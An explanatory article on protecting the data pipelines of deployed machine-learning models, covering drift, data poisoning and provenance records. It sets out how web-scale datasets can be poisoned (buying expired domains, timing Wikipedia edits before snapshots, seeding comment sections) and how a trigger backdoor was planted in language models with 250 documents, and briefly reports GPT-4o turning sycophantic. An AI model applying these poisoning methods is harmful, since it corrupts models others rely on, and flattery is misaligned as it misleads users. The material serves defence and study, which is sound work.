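# Securing the input data of deployed AI models as their environment changes

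## What a deployed model takes in, and what can go wrong with it

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Once the model is deployed, meaning that people or other software rely on it for real work, it keeps receiving new data. A spam filter receives new mail, a fraud detector new payments, and a chatbot new questions and documents. The world that produces this data changes, so the operator periodically updates the model with recent examples, and anyone who can shape those examples gains some influence over the model. Securing the input data of a deployed model means keeping the model current while limiting that influence.

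The *input data pipeline* is the chain of steps that collects, labels, stores and delivers the data a model learns from or acts on. Suppose a company runs a malware classifier, a model that sorts program files into harmful and harmless. The company receives 10,000 new files a month, and its analysts check 500 of them by hand. Once a month, it retrains the classifier on the files from the last 12 months, a span called the *retraining window*. The window holds 120,000 files, 6,000 of which analysts have checked.

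A workload of 500 files is realistic. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection with few labels, puts a typical analyst's output at about 80 files a day, so one person would need a little over six working days.

### The stages of the pipeline

The first step is collecting data. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run models in production, describes this as finding new data, bringing it into one central store, and cleaning it. The malware company accepts files, discards duplicates and damaged copies, and turns each remaining file into *features*, which are numbers the model can process, such as the file's size or how often it calls certain system functions.

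Labelling attaches the correct answer to each example. Some companies pay crowd workers to do this through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others employ their own annotators. Labelling malware requires specialists. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) gives two ways to label a suspicious file: taking the program apart by hand, or running it in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Both are too slow to use on every file, so operators choose which new files to label, usually those whose labels would improve the model most. Amalapuram and colleagues pick the files their detector is least certain about. Under such a rule, analysts will seldom see a file that the model confidently classes as harmless. The illustrative company has 9,500 files a month that no analyst has labelled. It can leave them out of training or accept cheaper labels, such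 as those from antivirus products.

Stored files need protection for as long as updates use them. A file that arrives in January, for example, stays in the window for twelve monthly updates. If someone alters the file or its label in March, every update from then until December uses the altered version.

To update the model, the operator either trains a new one on the stored data or continues training the existing one on the new labels. Engineers then compare the new version with the running model on labelled examples held back from training. They may release the new version to a growing share of users, and they record the change in case they have to return to the old one.

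Monitoring tracks the inputs a deployed model receives and the answers it produces. A monitor might measure the share of empty values in a column, or raise an alarm when the classifier suddenly flags twice as many files as usual. Later, the company learns whether some of the answers were correct. A customer may complain that the classifier blocked a harmless program, or a file that it passed may turn out to be ransomware. The company adds these cases to its labelled data.

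*Label delay*, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was correct, can be long. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give several examples, including a bank that may confirm a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge and a lender that learns of a default months after granting the loan. Until the outcomes are known, the operator cannot measure the model's current accuracy.

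Any data that reaches a deployed model can later become training data, so for security the machine learning pipeline is better described as a loop than as a straight line. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) describe something closer to a loop, with data collected on a schedule. Published descriptions are often linear. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes a pipeline that starts with data collection and ends with deployment and monitoring.

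### Data to learn from and data to act on

Training data changes the model itself, whereas an input at the time of use affects only the answer to that input, unless the operator keeps it. Many language-model systems also have a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents that the system searches and reads when it answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an operator can change the information such a system uses without retraining the model. A false document in the store can therefore spoil answers without changing the model.

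Logging removes the separation between the inputs a model acts on and the examples it learns from. A file that a customer scanned becomes a training example when the malware company saves it, labels it and puts it into the window.

In some products, user data can change the model within hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how software in the editor records what users do with the model's suggestions and how the company converts these reactions into rewards. The company then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

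Outcomes that are fed back to a model as data can do damage even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal based on genuine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably added to the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

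### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance on these problems from the Artificial Intelligence Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In its press release of 22 May 2025, the NSA singles out system owners and administrators who already run AI systems or plan to.

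The guidance covers three risks. The *data supply chain* is the route by which data reaches an organisation, often through third parties whose collections may contain errors or planted material. *Maliciously modified data* is data that someone has tampered with to corrupt the model. *Data drift* is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs to a working system, and the agencies regard it as natural and expected.

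A table in the guidance assigns these risks to six stages in the life of an AI system. Supply-chain risk appears at every stage, malicious modification from data collection onwards, and drift only in the last two, when the system is in use. This assignment suits a model that developers train once. If a company retrains its model every month, the drifted inputs from March become part of the training data in April, so drift reaches the earlier stages too. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies allow for this by asking operators to validate the system again whenever new data or user feedback goes into the model, and to protect that data as strictly as the original training data.

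### How the data drifts

*Drift* here means any change over time in the data a deployed model meets, compared with the data it was trained on. Two kinds are worth separating. Write X for the features of an input and Y for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer then splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The first factor, P(X), describes which inputs turn up and how often. The second, P(Y | X), describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Leest and colleagues call a change in P(X) *feature drift* and a change in P(Y | X) *concept drift*, but malware researchers often use "concept drift" for both.

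Suppose a pizzeria uses a model to predict delivery times from distance. A housing estate opens at the edge of town and long trips become more common, though a trip of any given length takes as long as before. This is feature drift, and it makes the predictions less accurate if the model has seen few long trips. If the council instead lowers the speed limit, the mix of distances stays the same but each trip takes longer, which is concept drift.

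The joint guidance gives three causes of drift that need different repairs. One is an upstream change of units, from miles to kilometres. When the pizzeria's map supplier makes this switch, a five-mile trip arrives as 8 and the model predicts the time for an eight-mile trip, though neither the customers nor the roads have changed. Leest and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing a feature's true value from the value the pipeline records. The recorded distances show feature drift, and because an 8 now goes with shorter journeys than it used to, the records also show apparent concept drift.

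The right repair is to convert the column to a single unit. Retraining would give the model data that mixes miles and kilometres without labelling them. Such faults can be hard to recognise. In Leest and colleagues' example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, but a database error leaves some users unmatched to their listening records and fills in zeros. On the monitor, this looks the same as users losing interest.

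Another cause is a new kind of malware, which gives the classifier files unlike any in its training data. This is at least feature drift. If the new programs also imitate traits that used to mark harmless software, the relation between features and correct answers changes too. Harmless software also changes. Amalapuram and colleagues note that thousands of software companies release programs that differ significantly from those in the training data.

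The last cause on the list is a company merger. Staff from one firm begin opening the other firm's files, and an intrusion-detection model may flag them. The inputs may be new to the model, but the main problem is concept drift, because an access pattern that once pointed to a break-in is now ordinary work. The operator has to update the model to reflect normal access in the merged company.

### Attacks and basic protections

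*Data poisoning* means deliberately altering or adding data that a model will learn from in order to change its later behaviour. In *clean-label poisoning*, every added example has the correct label, so checking the labels will not expose the attack. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic for malware classifiers, because attackers can submit files to the platforms that collect threats, and the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

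A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first such attack was BadNets, in 2017. Its designers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had picked. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class.

*Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that an unchanged model produces the wrong output. For example, a malware author might add harmless code to a program until the classifier labels it safe. Evasion requires no access to training data, whereas a backdoor attacker usually needs to influence both training, to plant the trigger, and a later input, to present it.

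Retraining can turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. Suppose the company uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels for the 9,500 files that no analyst checks. A malicious file that evades the classifier in March then enters the April update labeled "harmless". Amalapuram and colleagues warn that methods that label their own training data are prone to such self-poisoning.

A *threat model* is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know, and what they can change, and when. For the malware company, it might begin with a malware author who wants one program to pass, can submit any number of files at any time, and has no control over the analysts' verdicts.

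The defences repeatedly use two tools from cryptography. A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. Under NIST's *Hash function* glossary entry, finding two different files with the same hash must be computationally infeasible, so a matching hash is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file. A *digital signature* is a value that a signer computes from data with a secret key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, it lets others verify where the data came from and that the data is intact, and it prevents the signer from denying the signature later. Both tools protect data only from the moment someone applies them, so a file that an attacker poisoned before sending it to the company passes either check.

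### Stale or open to influence

Never updating a model on new data would prevent poisoning through updates, but the model would go stale. In malware detection this happens faster because malware developers adapt their programs to evade defences, and a classifier that never changes is easier to evade. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with language models, describes this adaptation and cites earlier work showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

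Accepting new data gives outsiders influence over a deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because its normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to treat those signals as normal, so that a later attack goes unnoticed.

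An operator can also retrain a model only after detecting drift, a policy between never updating it and updating it on a regular schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares all three. Its starting expectation is that retraining after drift can come close to the accuracy of scheduled retraining with less work. Fewer updates give an attacker fewer chances to poison the training data, but each update still uses data from outside.

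The malware company could also rely more heavily on the files its analysts have checked, but such labels are scarce. Amalapuram and colleagues measured how much this scarcity reduces detection. They trained detectors on five months of BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs, and tested them on the next seven, scoring how well they detected unseen malware over the whole test period, with 1 as the best possible score. An existing method scored 0.795 with a fully labelled training set and 0.613 with a partly labelled one. Their own method, SEED, scored 0.810 with partial labels because it also learns from the unlabelled files. It matches each one to a suitable labelled file and trains the detector to represent the two alike. In the illustrative company, analysts have not checked 19 of every 20 new files, and some of these may come from the people the classifier is supposed to stop.

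## Collecting data from sources the operator does not control

Operators take much of their data from web pages, shared databases, customers and sensors. The right protection at the point of collection depends on the source, because outsiders control different things in each. Someone who owns a web domain can change its pages for years, whereas a vandal on Wikipedia may have only minutes before an editor undoes the change.

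An operator that never collects or uses web data itself is still exposed to its errors if it builds on another company's model. The NSA and its partner agencies warn that inaccurate material can compromise the models trained on it and any later models built on them.

### Lists of web links

Publishers of very large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses with captions and leave users to download the pictures. This saves the publishers storage costs and avoids some privacy and copyright problems, but it also means that the publisher and the user visit each address at different times. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this gap, called *split-view poisoning*, in which the user downloads a different picture from the one the publisher listed at that address.

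The attack uses expired domains. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses return. The captions in the published list stay the same, so the attacker looks for cheap domains whose images have suitable captions. To make a model mistake a particular picture for an apple, the attacker buys domains that hosted images with "apple" in the caption and serves that picture at each address.

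Carlini and colleagues found that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each image collection they studied for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, their text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across ten collections, while their table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Even the lowest figure matches the 0.01% that earlier poisoning attacks often required. New collections are also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

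The NSA and its partners write in their May 2025 guidance that roughly $1,000 buys enough control for effective poisoning in many cases, and $60 in some. Both sums match the paper, but the agencies do not say how much of the data the money buys.

The best evidence that poisoning so small a share of the data is enough comes from an experiment by Carlini and colleagues. They swapped some images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, and trained an image-and-text model on it. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, using only domains that together cost at most $1,000. The trained model misclassified six of the ten pictures as the class the researchers had chosen. In a similar attack targeting a second set of ten pictures, all harmless, an image-safety filter built on the model flagged nine.

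The defence is to check each image's hash at download. The publisher computes the hash when adding the image to the list, and the user's software recomputes it and discards any image that does not match. Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, who then released such hashes for six collections. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

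Some users have a reason to leave strict hash checking off, since it discards harmless images that websites have resized, cropped or re-encoded, along with any poisoned ones. The researchers compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A *perceptual hash*, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it.

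During peer review, the programme committee objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted their findings. The fix is well known, as the committee said, but it helps an operator only if the publisher supplies the hashes.

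A hash check is also useful only when the old content is the right content, as in a picture collection that should not change. An operator who downloads a price list or a news page wants the latest version, which will fail the check. The NSA guidance recommends that publishers periodically download their sources again and verify, flag or remove whatever has changed. Someone then has to judge the new versions, which is hard for hundreds of millions of entries.

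### Scheduled snapshots

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Vandals often edit its articles, but other editors usually undo the damage within minutes. A published copy keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied, even if an editor repairs the page a minute later. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a harmful edit just before the copying software reaches the page.

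The attacker has to predict that moment, and Wikipedia's routine makes this possible. Several programs copy the articles in the order of their ID numbers and at about the same pace each time, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia publishes the start time. Write t₀ for the start of the coming snapshot and tᵢ for the time when the software copies article i. With the corresponding times from the previous snapshot,

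tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

If the snapshot software reached a Wikipedia article 6 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot and the next one starts at 01:00, an attacker would edit the article shortly before 07:20. Wikipedia does not list when each article is copied, but its public edit history shows which edits made it into a snapshot and which came too late. Carlini and colleagues used these edits to work out when articles had been copied, and in most cases they could predict the next copying time to within about 30 minutes.

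If the attacker edits too early, someone may revert the change before the snapshot, and a late edit won't be included. The researchers measured how fast editors had reverted changes over 18 months and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance the two risks could poison 6.5% of the documents in a snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that malicious actors could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The NSA guidance therefore overstates the result when it says that this analysis "demonstrated" it. The researchers expect limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses to keep a real attacker below 6.5%, but their estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes only one attempt per article. The same method gave shares from 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages,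 with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often easier to poison because the software copies them faster and more predictably.

Wikipedia could make it harder for attackers to time their edits by copying articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a harmful edit in place throughout the copying to be sure it was included. If copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of the targeted articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be copied without the harmful edit. The protection is weaker if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the edit.

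Wikipedia could also delay the release to apply corrections from trusted moderators. According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism corrected in time from 50% to 90%.

An operator can add this delay without Wikipedia's help. It can take a snapshot, wait a day, check the public edit history and drop any passage that editors have since removed. This makes the data one day older. The delay does not stop edits that look valid to human readers, and attackers may choose rarely visited articles or languages with few moderators.

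### Open crawls

A *crawl* is a bulk copy of web pages that software collects, largely by following links. Common Crawl, a regularly updated public crawl, supplies most of the text in several open training sets. Nobody has approved an original version of these pages, so users have no reference hash to check their copies against, and no group of editors monitors all the pages.

Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to poison many sites instead of one. They did not test this. The NSA guidance recommends the same approach and advises organisations that cannot properly examine crawled data not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

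Agreement is good evidence only if the sites are independent. Comment sections weaken it, because one person with a posting program can put the same claim on thousands of sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

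P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with short questions and answers of their own. Standard software kept 71.9% of these comments when it converted the pages to plain text. Filters for junk, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection.

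Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. In their estimate, they counted every page with comments as open to the attacker, although moderators or login requirements may block some posts. They also tried automatically placed advertisements and found that these would not work, because the crawler does not extract the advertisement's text.

A rule that accepts data only when multiple sites agree also makes it harder to keep a model current. A new product or kind of fraud appears on only a few sites at first, so the rule discards true reports until more sites carry them.

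### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Since larger models train on more text, this suggested that poisoning becomes harder as models grow. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew.

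The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They usually trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

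Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

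The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. Using 500 documents gave a similar result. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish on cue may need more examples. Souly and colleagues leave open how many documents it would take to make an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, do something harmful in particular circumstances. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier attacks on agents relied on access to later stages, such as fine-tuning data or the agent's memory, which an arbitrary web user cannot reach. Users can influence these later stages more easily in products that learn from their reactions.

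Souly and colleagues also did not show that such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their small test suggests that it may not. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then almost eliminated the backdoor by training the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. However, these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and an operator who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

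Graf and colleagues combine the count of 250 with their own inclusion rate and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the number is about 190,000. Only about 6,300 of these pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would have to post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

Yet 250 comments contain much less text than 250 documents. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words. Gibberish is also easier to remove than false claims. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this erased the gibberish attack but left about two thirds of planted false claims in place.

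One experiment planted texts in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The texts favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. The models came to prefer the favoured company. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The experiment varied the share of poisoned text and used no trigger, so it does not replicate the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

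### Outnumbering the poison with clean data

One remedy in the NSA guidance is to add more clean training data, for instance by making slightly varied copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. The agencies say this requires the poisoned samples to be few.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues count against this advice. Their largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents, as little as 0.00016% of the training tokens, worked about equally well in both. When they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. In the equations they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely rises as the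 dataset grows.

Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakened the attack. In one fine-tuning test, the researchers put all the poisoned examples first, and the 100,000 clean examples that followed brought the attack's success rate close to zero. A backdoor planted during initial training faded more slowly.

The results suggest that clean data is better used to train an existing model further than added during the original training, although the agencies state that adding it works only during training and cannot help a model that is already trained. An operator who updates a model regularly could benefit if the new data is clean. However, an attacker who keeps posting will add new poisoned data to each update, so the benefit depends heavily on how the operator retrains.

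### Threat feeds, user reports and sensors

The malware company from the earlier example relies less on the open web, but outsiders still supply much of its data. Many security companies draw on VirusTotal, a service to which anyone can submit a file for dozens of antivirus products to examine. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes a 2020 case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one program into many variants and had submitted them within a short time. Many of the variants did not run, yet several antivirus vendors classified them as that ransomware.

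The case is evidence of misleading labels in a shared feed, but it includes no measurement of any model's loss of accuracy. A company can limit such damage by running a file before accepting its label and by counting a group of near-identical files as one example. The NSA guidance recommends removing near-duplicates so that a model does not fit them too closely. In a shared feed, this also limits how much weight one submitter can gain by sending many versions of the same file.

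Mail services take labels from the "spam" and "not spam" buttons, and spammers can press them too by opening accounts. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail.

As one defence, a service can give more weight to reports from accounts with a good record. Suppose 1,000 accounts opened last week mark a message as legitimate, while 200 long-standing users mark it as spam. With equal votes, the message passes. If each new account counts for a tenth of a vote, the result is 100 against 200 and the message stays classified as spam. Spammers can respond by letting accounts age or by stealing established ones, so the service also needs a random sample of messages that its own staff have labelled.

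A working sensor can still deliver false data. For example, a refrigerated warehouse might train a model on temperature readings to predict compressor failures. If someone tapes a heat pack to the thermometer, the device correctly measures the heat next to it and signs the reading. The signature is valid even though the reading misrepresents the warehouse's temperature, because the tampering happened before the device took the measurement.

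The warehouse needs another measurement that the heat pack does not affect, such as a second thermometer across the room or the compressor's power use. If one thermometer rises eight degrees while the other stays level, staff should inspect the room before the reading enters the training data. The check is less reliable if the same person can reach both instruments, since they could falsify both readings.

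### Known attempts and their effects

Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for evidence that someone had already used split-view poisoning, but found none. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The closest match was a domain trader who answered every image request with an advertisement.

The Pravda network is a better-documented attempt to influence what language models read, although that intent is partly inferred. It is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites seemed poorly designed for human readers, so the organisation suggested that language models might be their real audience.

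Tests of the effect have produced different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. They attributed these cases mainly to a shortage of reliable sources on the questions asked. Many of the chatbots in these tests could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a page the system had just read. That would be retrieval poisoning, and little evidence of changes to the trained model.

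In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported that the anonymous organisers of Poison Fountain were asking website owners to link to pages of deliberately faulty program code. The organisers openly say they want crawlers to collect the code so that models trained on it get worse. The report is evidence only of an attempt. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to whether it will succeed, because that experiment planted one response to one trigger, while Poison Fountain aims to damage models in general.

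For general damage, the share of bad data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a share ε of the tokens. They then measured how much worse each model predicted clean text than a matching model trained on clean data alone. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

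Δ(ε) ≈ C · εᵃ

The constants C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple theory where the model's errors respond smoothly to the poison, a is 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to about a hundredth. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. They did not test backdoors, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the near-constant count. Under such a law, damage shrinks with the poisoned share, so Poison Fountain would have to supply a noticeable part of a developer's training data, even after filtering, to do much damage. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, similar filters removed 94.5% of the extracted comment pages.

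## Keeping collected data intact and traceable

The malware company keeps files in its training window for a year, so it needs a way to detect whether someone has altered a stored file or its label, and to trace how each training example was produced. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has been done to it. *Data lineage* is the part of this record that links each item to its sources and to whatever the pipeline later made from it.

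### One file from arrival to training

Suppose a customer of the malware company uploads a suspicious program on 8 January. The company's intake server computes the file's hash, writes an entry containing the hash, the time and the customer's account, and signs the entry with its secret key. The NSA guidance recommends signing data on arrival, with signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

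The server adds the entry to an *append-only record*, a log that takes new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The file itself goes into ordinary storage.

Two days later, an analyst runs the program, finds that it is ransomware and labels it "harmful". The label becomes a second entry, which includes the first entry's hash and is signed with the analyst's own key. Software then turns the file into features and stores them as a third entry, along with the first entry's hash and the software's version number. This follows the NSA guidance, under which anyone who permanently changes data should store the result as a new entry, with a note of the changes, and sign it. If a version of the software turns out to be faulty, the company can find all the features it produced and recompute them from the original files.

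Before the February update, the training software checks the three signatures. It also recomputes the hashes of the stored file and features and compares them with the record. Training starts only if all these checks pass.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs that automates these steps. The prototype hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a pipeline and signs a record of each transformation. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a user can trace a model back to its original data.

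Atlas's verification software first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the hashes match known good values. It then checks that the recorded operations ran as planned, and finally follows the lineage as far back as the user's policy requires. Because many operators rent their computers, Atlas runs the pipeline in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated, processor-protected area that can produce evidence of which code ran there.

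### How hashes expose a later change

An administrator with full access to a disk can rewrite any log on it, so "append-only" really means that nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed. One way to achieve this is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Write eᵢ for entry number i, hᵢ for its hash and H for the hash function. Then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an intruder changes the ransomware's label to "harmless" in March. This changes the entry's hash, which no longer matches the value used in the next entry. The intruder can make the chain consistent again by recomputing every later hash, but this changes the final hash. The company will notice if it has stored a copy of the old final hash where the intruder cannot reach it, for instance with an outside auditor. Entries added since the last copy lack this protection, so the company should send copies often.

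Checking one entry in a long chain means recomputing every hash after it. A *Merkle tree* is faster. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries,

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To check the first entry against the root, the software needs only two extra values, b and H(c, d). The number of extra values grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so checking one of the 120,000 files in the company's window takes 17 extra values.

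Atlas keeps its records in such a tree and can also start a new tree for each training cycle that includes the previous root. A company that retrains monthly would then have one short value per update that fixes all the recorded data up to that point.

If the check before training fails, operators following the NSA guidance abort the run and audit the whole database. The malware company can compare its tree with a backup's, starting at the root and following the mismatch down. If only one file differs, the company can find it in 17 steps. Staff can then restore the file and find out who had access to it. They also have to check whether an earlier update used the altered version, in case that update has to be undone.

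The files may have changed for a harmless reason, such as a failing disk. Aborting the update also leaves the old model in use while it becomes more outdated. An intruder who cannot alter files unnoticed could still damage a few before every update to keep the model out of date. Once the audit identifies the affected files, the company can avoid a long delay by training without them.

### What suppliers can vouch for

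The company's own record begins when the data arrives, so for anything earlier the company depends on statements from others. With *content credentials*, a camera or editing program attaches a signed list of such statements to a photograph, video or other media file, covering how the file was made, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

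TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains that software can check whether such a list belongs to a file and whether the file still matches it, and can show what the signer stated. It cannot confirm that the statements are accurate or that nothing happened before the first signature.

Operators often resize or crop pictures before training, so the pictures no longer match their original credentials. Editing software can sign the new version, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that users then have to trust that software. The paper also describes VerITAS, a system that instead proves mathematically that a picture differs from a signed original only by permitted edits.

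Many pictures have no credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), adding them is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove them. A missing credential is therefore poor evidence of forgery, and an operator who rejects every picture without one will lose many genuine pictures.

A *bill of materials* lists the components of a product. Software companies use these lists to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published the minimum elements of a bill of materials for AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of entries. One group covers datasets, and Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* lists its contents, including where the data came from,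 its statistical properties, its licence and the tools that created or modified it.

If the malware company buys a collection of samples, the bill might name the threat feeds the samples came from. If one of those feeds turns out to be poisoned, the company can check whether it has used that data. The bill lists only what the supplier says is in the collection. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that the new US minimum elements for software bills of materials include a digital signature, so recipients can confirm that a bill is genuine and unaltered. Those elements are not enough to fully verify that the bill is accurate.

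The NSA guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. An honest supplier could certify a collection with an undiscovered backdoor, so the certificate mainly gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. The agencies would ideally have suppliers disclose how they filter data and provide test results, which a buyer could examine.

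### Checking whether the values make sense

*Data validation* means testing data against fixed rules before the pipeline accepts it. A schema check tests whether the data has the right fields in the right format, such as whether every label at the malware company is either "harmful" or "harmless". A range check sets limits on a value, so a file with a negative size fails. A unit check confirms that a size is in bytes, not kilobytes.

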